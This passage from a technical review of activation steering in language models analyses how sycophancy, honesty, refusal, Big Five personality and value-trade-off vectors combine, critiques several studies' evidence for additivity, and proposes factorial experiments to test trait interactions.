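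Vectors for other traits may also have an honesty component. The purpose-built sycophancy vector that Kelkar and colleagues used as a reference is the difference between activations for sycophantic and honest answers. In a toy model with separate axes for sycophancy and honesty, such a vector is (1, −1). Adding an honesty vector of (0, 1) gives (1, 0), which returns honesty to its baseline. The honesty vector would seem to have failed because it only cancelled the dishonesty that the sycophancy vector added.

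Refusal vectors can affect accuracy. Across seven models, ablating the difference-in-means refusal direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by an average of 5.6 points. Wollschläger and colleagues trained another refusal direction with a penalty for changing answers to harmless prompts. Ablating that direction lowered scores by only 3.1 points, so at least some of the loss comes from the choice of vector, not from refusal. *SteeringSafety* also found that side effects depend on the steering method.

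### An experiment with all three vectors

No published experiment appears to have added honesty, sycophancy and refusal vectors together. Genadi and colleagues leave even joint steering for accuracy and sycophancy to future work.

The full design has eight cells. The most useful rival to three independent mechanisms is a single quantity, $m$, for readiness to please the user, which raises sycophancy and lowers both honesty and refusal. Suppose the sycophancy vector raises $m$ by 1 and the other two each lower it by 1:

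| Vectors added | One quantity | Three independent mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| None | $m = 0$: baseline | Baseline |
| Sycophancy | $m = 1$: sycophancy up, honesty and refusal down | Only sycophancy up |
| Honesty | $m = -1$: sycophancy down, honesty and refusal up | Only honesty up |
| Refusal | $m = -1$: the same as with honesty | Only refusal up |
| Sycophancy and honesty | $m = 0$: baseline | Sycophancy and honesty up |
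| Sycophancy and refusal | $m = 0$: baseline | Sycophancy and refusal up |
| Honesty and refusal | $m = -2$: sycophancy further down, honesty and refusal further up | Honesty and refusal up, sycophancy unchanged |
| All three | $m = -1$: the same as with honesty alone | All three up |

The pairs that include sycophancy are the most informative. As in the two-vector design, a rise in both sycophancy and refusal in the same cell would rule out a single quantity controlling both. The honesty and refusal pair is less useful because both should rise under either account.

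Each cell needs several sets of prompts:

| Prompts | Score |
|---|---|
| The user prefers one of two equally good options | Sycophancy: how often the model sides with the user |
| The model has instructions to hide a fault, and the user asks about faults | Honesty: how often it reveals the fault |
| Harmless requests that sound risky | Refusal: how often it declines |
| Questions about whether those requests could cause harm, with neutral answer labels | Perceived harmfulness |
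| The user states a true claim | Agreement with true claims |

The refusal prompts are harmless, so the model doesn't have to give dangerous answers. The first row covers only one kind of sycophancy, since the subtypes Vennemeyer and colleagues studied respond to different vectors. The last row would detect a general loss of agreement like the one Buchan found.

The refusal vector is the hardest to build. Contrasting replies that decline a harmless task with replies that perform it, balanced for honesty and sycophancy, would produce a vector for refusal in general, the kind that Wang and colleagues couldn't control reliably. Comparing harmful with harmless prompts gives a more effective vector but mixes in perceived harmfulness. As a compromise, a researcher can use Zhao and colleagues' four kinds of request, comparing refused with accepted requests separately among harmful and harmless ones,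 then averaging the two differences. None of the requests should include a user's opinion or an instruction to conceal anything.

Refusals can also create false interactions in the other scores, because a model that declines to answer can neither reveal a fault nor side with the user. Suppose the honesty vector raises the share of replies that reveal the fault from 40% to 70%, and the refusal vector makes the model decline half of all prompts at random. Adding the refusal vector halves those shares to 20% and 35%. The contrast is (35 − 20) − (70 − 40) = −15 points, even though the honesty vector has the same effect when the model answers.

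Scoring only the prompts that the model answers would fix this example. But if the model declined mainly when it would otherwise have lied, this would introduce the same bias as discarding damaged answers. It is safer to choose a refusal dose that clearly increases refusals of the risky-sounding requests but almost never causes refusals of the other prompts. If no such dose exists, the researcher can compare the probabilities of fixed honest and dishonest replies instead of letting the model write its own.

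A researcher with a limited budget can start with six cells: no vector, each vector alone, and the two pairs that include sycophancy. The researcher needs the remaining pair to test whether honesty and refusal interact, and the cell with all three vectors to test whether adding the third changes how the other two combine.

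## Testing personality traits and values

Two papers disagree about whether personality vectors combine independently. Both use the Big Five, psychologists' standard description of personality: openness to new ideas, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *PERSONA* that the vectors are nearly at right angles to each other and that their effects add predictably. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) report in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* that steering one trait changes others about as much as the target, even after they force the vectors to be at right angles.

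Both reports could be correct. Bhandari and colleagues steered one trait at a time, so they measured how steering each trait affected the others. Feng and colleagues' main evidence comes from adding two vectors, and the effects of two vectors can add even if each vector also changes other traits.

### Inventive plus Nervous

Feng and colleagues built a vector for each end of each trait, so openness has an Inventive vector and a Consistent one. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer questions under system prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait, took the difference in means and injected it at layer 20. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100. The scoring is one of the study's strengths, because GPT-4.1-mini's scores correlated at about 0.91 with the average ratings of three experts, who rated 200 answers on a five-point scale.

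One 2×2 experiment tested the model with no steering vector, with the Inventive or Nervous vector alone, and with both, each at a dose of 1. It also measured carelessness, because the Nervous and Careless vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.60.

| Vectors added | Inventive score | Nervous score | Careless score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
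| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |
| Interaction contrast | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.0 |

Each trait scores almost as high with both vectors as with its own vector alone. For carelessness, adding the separate effects to the baseline gives a predicted score of 11.2 (2.8 + 0.7 + 7.7), exactly the observed score.

Few published studies report all four cells for two different traits, and these results are very close to additive. But they cover only one pair of traits at one dose and have no error estimates. Elsewhere in the paper, three runs per condition gave 95% intervals of about ±1.2 points. If every cell were that noisy, the interval for an interaction contrast would be about ±2.4 points, so an exact match would be partly luck.

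The carelessness prediction is also a weak test. The Inventive vector adds only 0.7 points, so the prediction would have been 10.5 if that vector had no effect. It would have been 13.1 if the two vectors multiplied carelessness instead of adding to it. All three predictions lie within about 2.6 points of one another.

Feng and colleagues also chose a pair of vectors that are nearly at right angles. Other pairs overlap much more. Calm and Dependable have a cosine of 0.75, Outgoing and Careless 0.64, and Calm and Careless −0.71. The vectors are therefore not all "approximately orthogonal", and the additive result may not extend to the pairs that overlap most.

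Four of the ten vectors barely raised their own trait at a dose of 1. Dependable (93.5 to 93.7), Calm (96.1 to 96.6) and Compassionate (90.8 to 95.9) were already close to the ceiling. Self-interested rose only from 7.7 to 12.6, which the researchers attribute to safety training. Adding a second vector to one of these four would be a weak test of additivity, because the first vector has almost no effect for the second to change.

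The paper's subtraction tests have a similar problem. Subtracting the Solitary vector from the Outgoing vector raised extraversion more than using Outgoing alone. But the vectors for opposite ends of a trait have roughly opposite directions, so subtracting Solitary is much like adding more Outgoing, as in a sham experiment.

### Outgoing with Compassionate

Feng and colleagues present another experiment as evidence that the traits are causally independent. They kept the Outgoing vector at a dose of 1 and varied the Compassionate vector from −1 to 2. At layer 20, agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. The results were similar at four neighbouring layers.

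This shows that the Compassionate vector has a small cross-effect on extraversion when the Outgoing vector is present. It can't show whether the Outgoing vector changes what the Compassionate vector does, because every cell contains the Outgoing vector. The paper's single-vector results supply the missing cells for agreeableness:

| Compassionate dose | Agreeableness without Outgoing | Agreeableness with Outgoing |
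|---|---|---|
| −1 | 71.8 | 85.3 |
| 0 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| 1 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| 2 | 97.1 | 98.4 |

At positive doses the columns nearly match, as additivity predicts, but the scores are near the ceiling. At a dose of −1, the Compassionate vector lowers agreeableness by 19.0 points alone but by only 5.7 when combined with the Outgoing vector. The interaction contrast is 13.3 points, far more than noise in either experiment seems to explain. Perhaps outgoing answers stay friendly even when the other vector pushes against compassion.

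This calculation assumes that scores from the two experiments are comparable. They probably are, because the paper describes the same scoring method for both, and Outgoing alone gives an extraversion score of 85.0 in each. If so, the data that Feng and colleagues offer as evidence of independence contain a substantial interaction.

### Cross-effects after orthogonalising

Bhandari and colleagues built their vectors from text labelled as high or low in each trait. They steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B up and down on one trait, interviewed the models with questions from a Big Five questionnaire, and had GPT-4o-mini score all five traits from 1 to 5. Each effect is the score after steering up minus the score after steering down, so the largest possible effect is 4 points.

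They compared the original vectors with five adjusted sets. The greedy scheme takes the traits in order and removes from each vector its overlap with the earlier ones. A selective version does this only where the cosine exceeds 0.5 in size, and a softer version removes just half of such overlaps. The remaining two schemes treat all the traits alike. The full version is

$$D' = (DD^{\top})^{-1/2}D$$

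where the rows of $D$ are the five vectors at unit length. This turns every vector just far enough to put them all at right angles. For example, two vectors 60 degrees apart would each turn by 15 degrees. The table gives each trait's self-effect, followed by its largest cross-effect and the trait affected.

| Steered trait | Llama, original | Llama, right angles | Ministral, original | Ministral, right angles |
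|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1; −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9; −3.0 (neuroticism) | 3.3; 3.3 (agreeableness) | 3.1; 2.8 (agreeableness) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9; −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9; 2.6 (agreeableness) | 2.2; −2.0 (neuroticism) | 2.4; 2.0 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0; −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0; −2.5 (neuroticism) | 3.1; 3.3 (agreeableness) | 3.3; 3.0 (agreeableness) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3; 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7; −3.1 (neuroticism) | 2.7; −3.3 (neuroticism) | 2.8; −2.3 (neuroticism) |
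| Neuroticism | 3.1; −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2; −3.1 (agreeableness) | 0.7; −1.2 (extraversion) | 0.1; −1.1 (extraversion) |

In Llama, putting the vectors at right angles reduced the average size of the largest cross-effect only from 3.1 to 2.9 points. In Ministral, it fell from 2.6 to 2.2. The neuroticism vector barely worked in Ministral, so that row provides little evidence about how the traits are related.

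These tables have no error estimates, but comparing two versions of the symmetric scheme gives a rough substitute. The milder version should have left some overlap, but its published diagnostics match those of the full version, so the two are effectively repeats. Their results in Llama differ by at most 0.25 points. The cross-effects are therefore far too large to be noise, although some of the small reductions could be noise.

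Bhandari and colleagues reject the greedy scheme because, they say, it destroyed the meaning of some vectors. In Llama, the conscientiousness and extraversion vectors did work backwards, but about as strongly as the originals had worked forwards. That looks more like a reversed sign, which common software for this calculation can produce, than lost meaning. If we ignore the signs, the average cross-effect in Llama was 1.6 points with the greedy scheme and 2.2 with the symmetric one, while the self-effects averaged 3.0 and 3.1. The greedy scheme also made the agreeableness vector much more selective, reducing its largest cross-effect to 1.9 points. Orthogonalising therefore helped more in Llama than the main results suggest, though it left large cross-effects and helped less in Ministral.

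Removing the overlap between vectors also seems to reduce fluency. Llama's fluency scores were lower with the adjusted vectors than in the group's earlier study, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025). For steering towards extraversion, fluency fell from 4.9 to 3.8 out of 5. The earlier study found that making the vectors strictly orthogonal weakened steering substantially. The later study found little loss of strength, so the loss may depend on how researchers remove the overlap.

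Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the vectors move the model along a broad social axis. In Llama, for instance, the openness vector raises conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and lowers neuroticism. People show some of the same pattern. In *ActTraitBench* (2026), 94 people's extraversion scores correlated at −0.44 with neuroticism and 0.39 with conscientiousness. Vectors built from human-like text could reproduce these correlations.

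Llama's Big Five scores are far from independent, but they depend on at least two internal quantities. With the vectors at right angles, the openness vector raised openness by 2.9 points, conscientiousness by 1.9 and extraversion by 3.0. If one quantity controlled all three, anything that raised conscientiousness would also raise extraversion. But the conscientiousness vector raised conscientiousness by 2.9 and lowered extraversion by 1.1, whereas the two traits are positively correlated in humans. The same contradiction appears with three of the other adjusted sets.

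### Training each vector on shifted activations

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* proposes Sequential Adaptive Steering, a method based on the premise that vectors built separately won't work together. The researchers first train a classifier to distinguish activations for, say, high- and low-extraversion text, and use its weights as the steering vector. For the next trait, they collect activations both without the first vector and with it at random strengths, and train a new classifier on the mixture. They build each later vector the same way, with all the earlier vectors active.

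The method was tested in Llama-3-8B, with the aim of raising extraversion and neuroticism and lowering agreeableness. GPT-4 scored the traits from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how surprising text is to a language model, and a sharp rise usually means the text has degraded.

| Condition | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
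| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

The paper attributes the result to a mismatch between the later vectors and the shifted activations, which would be an interaction inside the model. But a classifier trained this way will change direction even if there is no interaction.

Suppose vector A shifts every activation by the same amount, $\mathbf{s}$. A difference-in-means vector for trait B would be the same with and without A, because the shift cancels:

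$$(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{B}^{+} + \mathbf{s}) - (\boldsymbol{\mu}_{B}^{-} + \mathbf{s}) = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{B}^{+} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{B}^{-}$$

A classifier's weights also depend on how much the activations vary. Suppose the high-B and low-B groups differ by 1 along each of two axes, and both groups have a variance of 1 along each axis. A simple linear classifier weights each axis by the difference divided by the variance, which gives (1, 1). If adding random amounts of A raises the variance along the first axis by 9, to 10, the weights become (0.1, 1). The new vector is almost perpendicular to A's direction, even though adding A didn't change the average difference between the groups.

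The need for sequential training is therefore good evidence that the original vectors overlapped, as their cosines also showed, but weak evidence that the traits interact. A better test would be to recompute B's difference-in-means vector while steering with A. If the vector changes by more than the extraction noise, A must shift high-B and low-B examples differently.

The behavioural results can't settle the question either, because the comparison includes no conditions with only one vector. The separately trained vectors also raised perplexity to 2.7 times its normal level, so they may have failed because they damaged the text.

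### Directions for two traits at once

Adding two vectors assumes that a model represents a creative and logical character, for example, as the creative part plus the logical part. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* by extracting a joint direction from examples that show both traits. They used eight "functions" from Carl Jung's theory of personality, such as introverted thinking and extroverted intuition, as their traits. Psychologists have validated this theory far less than the Big Five, and the researchers use it only as a set of scores.

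They collected self-descriptions of more than 2,100 fictional characters and scored each character by having a model answer a questionnaire in that role. To find the direction for a single function, they took the ten highest- and ten lowest-scoring characters, recorded the model's activations while it answered five open questions as each character, and computed the difference between the two groups' means. For a joint direction, they ranked the characters by the sum of two scores and repeated these steps.

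They then found the combination of the two single directions that came closest to the joint one:

$$\mathbf{u}_{12} = w_1\mathbf{u}_1 + w_2\mathbf{u}_2 + \mathbf{r}$$

The residual $\mathbf{r}$ is what the single directions can't reproduce. Since $\mathbf{u}_{12}$ has length 1, a residual of length 0 would mean a perfect fit and a residual of 1 would mean no fit at all. Across 12 pairs, the average residuals were:

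| Model | The pair's own functions | Unrelated functions | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The unrelated functions are the more useful comparison because they show how much any two personality directions have in common. Using the correct functions instead halved the residual in every model. Introverted intuition with extroverted thinking fitted best, with residuals from 0.05 to 0.24, and introverted sensing with extroverted intuition fitted worst, with residuals from 0.60 to 0.68.

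In half of Gemma's pairs, one of the two weights was 0.15 or less, so the joint direction was mostly one function's direction. Gemma's low residuals therefore don't mean that its traits combine better.

The residual has simpler possible explanations than an effect that appears only when two traits occur together. Characters who score high on two functions will also differ from low scorers on the other six, and those differences become part of the joint direction. Fitting the joint direction with all eight single directions would show how much of the residual these differences explain. The residual could also be noise, because vectors built from as few as ten examples per group can be unstable. Zai and colleagues could measure this noise by extracting each joint direction twice from different characters.

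Shared examples could bias the fit the other way. A character who scores near the top on both functions can be in the high group for the joint direction and for each single-function direction, so all three directions include that character's quirks. The unrelated directions are less likely to share those quirks.

Zai and colleagues steered Llama with one joint direction for introverted thinking and extroverted intuition, and both scores changed. They didn't steer with the fitted sum. If the fitted sum had the same effects on behaviour as the joint direction, the residual would matter little. If the joint direction worked much better, adding two single vectors would be a poor way to represent a model that has both traits.

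### A theorem on combining personas

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, give conditions under which two persona vectors should both work. They add one vector at full strength and the other at a dose of $\lambda$:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{v}_i + \lambda\mathbf{v}_j$$

Let $c$ be the cosine between the vectors. The theorem says that if $c$ is zero or positive, both traits appear strongly whenever

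$$\lambda \ge 1 - c + C\beta$$

Here $\beta$ measures how far the model departs from an idealised one, and $C$ is a constant. If $c$ is negative, the theorem implies that no value of $\lambda$ works for both traits.

If two vectors have length 1 and a positive cosine $c$, adding the first at a dose of 1 and the second at a dose of $\lambda$ moves the activation $1 + \lambda c$ along the first trait's direction and $c + \lambda$ along the second's. If each trait needs a movement of 1, the second reaches it when $\lambda$ is $1 - c$. With a cosine of 0.4, a dose of 0.6 is enough.

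The proof assumes that each vector works almost perfectly alone and that a persona mainly amplifies the activation along its own direction. It also assumes that a trait's score rises linearly as the activation moves along that direction, apart from an error that grows with the square of the total steering strength. An interaction between two vectors grows with the product of their strengths, so it is part of that error. The theorem therefore assumes that interactions are small and can't be evidence that they are.

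The negative case follows only if the theorem assumes that each vector is just strong enough to produce its trait. Suppose instead that each vector pushes its trait twice as far as necessary and their cosine is −0.2. Adding both at full strength still moves each trait 1.6 times as far as necessary, so both appear. Even with that assumption, much of the conflict comes from keeping each dose at its original strength. With a cosine of −0.5, raising both doses from 1 to 2 moves each trait by the full 1, as long as the scores remain linear under such a large push.

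The paper's experiments evaluate a way of measuring personality from activations and don't test the theorem. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that real trait directions are correlated. But the results are relevant to how precisely anyone can measure an interaction. In Qwen2.5-7B, judged extraversion scores varied with a standard deviation of 15.3 points when the questions changed. Repeated runs on one set of questions, like those in *PERSONA*, don't capture this variation.

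### Trade-offs between values

In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) asked a similar question about values such as honesty and privacy, namely whether a direction for one conflict between values can come from data on other conflicts. In one request, a user who has never visited a cousin's café asks for a five-star review of it, so honesty conflicts with helpfulness. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each value, and the difference between the values' scores measured the trade-off.

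In the version they used for steering, each value $i$ has a single number, $\lambda_i$, on a shared axis $\mathbf{a}$. The direction for a conflict between values $i$ and $j$ is

$$\mathbf{w}_{ij} = (\lambda_i - \lambda_j)\,\mathbf{a}$$

Che and Wu could therefore compose a direction for honesty against helpfulness without using any examples of that conflict. They tested composed directions on eight conflicts in Qwen2.5-7B, with 40 answers for each combination of conflict, direction and dose. Moving from a negative to a positive dose of the composed directions changed the trade-off by 42.8 points on average, which was 73% of the 59.0-point change from directions fitted to each conflict. Random directions changed it by 3.2 points. The composed directions moved the average trade-off the intended way in all eight conflicts.

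"Composing" directions here only means choosing which way to push along one axis, without adding an honesty vector to a privacy vector. Suppose privacy has a value of 0.4 on the axis, honesty 0.2 and helpfulness −0.3. The direction for privacy against helpfulness is $0.7\mathbf{a}$, and the one for honesty against helpfulness is $0.5\mathbf{a}$. Che and Wu scale directions to length 1 before steering, which makes these two identical. Honesty against privacy is $-0.2\mathbf{a}$, which becomes the same vector reversed.

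Read this way, the result is evidence that the value conflicts overlap. A direction fitted to one conflict often worked on others too, and 86% of 90 comparisons showed a change of more than 10 points the intended way. The axis mostly separates helpfulness and respect for autonomy from protective values such as harmlessness and privacy. It is worse at distinguishing protective values from one another. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction for fairness against privacy was almost at right angles to the axis.

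The steering results have no error estimates, and each conflict had only one random direction as a control. Some test requests had also helped the researchers choose the steering settings. Their method of steering wouldn't suit a factorial experiment either, because it sets the activation's position along the axis to a fixed value:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (\alpha - \mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{u}$$

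If two composed directions lie on the same axis, the later one overwrites the earlier one.

### Differences that could reconcile the results

The choice of pairs and doses may explain much of the disagreement over personality. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* used nearly the same method as *PERSONA*, with vectors built from contrasting system prompts and injected at layer 20, but in Qwen3-8B and at a dose of 2.5. Among pairs in which neither trait was already strong without steering, a third were destructive, with both traits scoring more than 20 points lower than when each was steered alone. Feng and colleagues tested a nearly perpendicular pair at a dose of 1. Bhandari and colleagues compared steering up with steering down, and many of their effects covered three-quarters of the scale. When effects are that large, the limits of the scale can distort the relative sizes of self-effects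 and cross-effects.

The source of the vectors matters too. A system prompt can specify nervousness alone, while text labelled as high in neuroticism will probably also be lower in extraversion, as people high in neuroticism tend to be. How the vectors are calculated may also matter. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found little overlap between Big Five directions when it estimated them by regression. Zai and colleagues note, however, that those directions predicted personality better than they steered it. That limits their use in this kind of test, which needs vectors that change behaviour. *The Steerable Self*, a comparison of methods in small Llama models, found that activation addition gave the most consistent dose response, while steering with classifier directions was unreliable.

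Some of the difference could also come from how the traits were measured. An interview with Big Five questions can lead the model to present a whole character, and a judge may rate a cheerful character as more open, agreeable and calm all at once. This is less likely with questions written for one trait.

Scoring the same steered model both ways would show how much of the disagreement comes from measurement. The experiment could use Feng and colleagues' vectors for Outgoing and Careless, which have a cosine of 0.64. Both traits respond strongly to steering and start well below the ceiling. The experiment should include all four cells at doses of 0.5 and 1, and repeat them for Inventive and Nervous. If only the interview produces large cross-effects, the scoring explains much of the difference between the two papers. If Outgoing and Careless are also additive despite their overlap, Feng and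 colleagues' claim will have passed a much harder test. The same run could include the Compassionate vector at a dose of −1, with and without Outgoing, to check the 13-point interaction directly.
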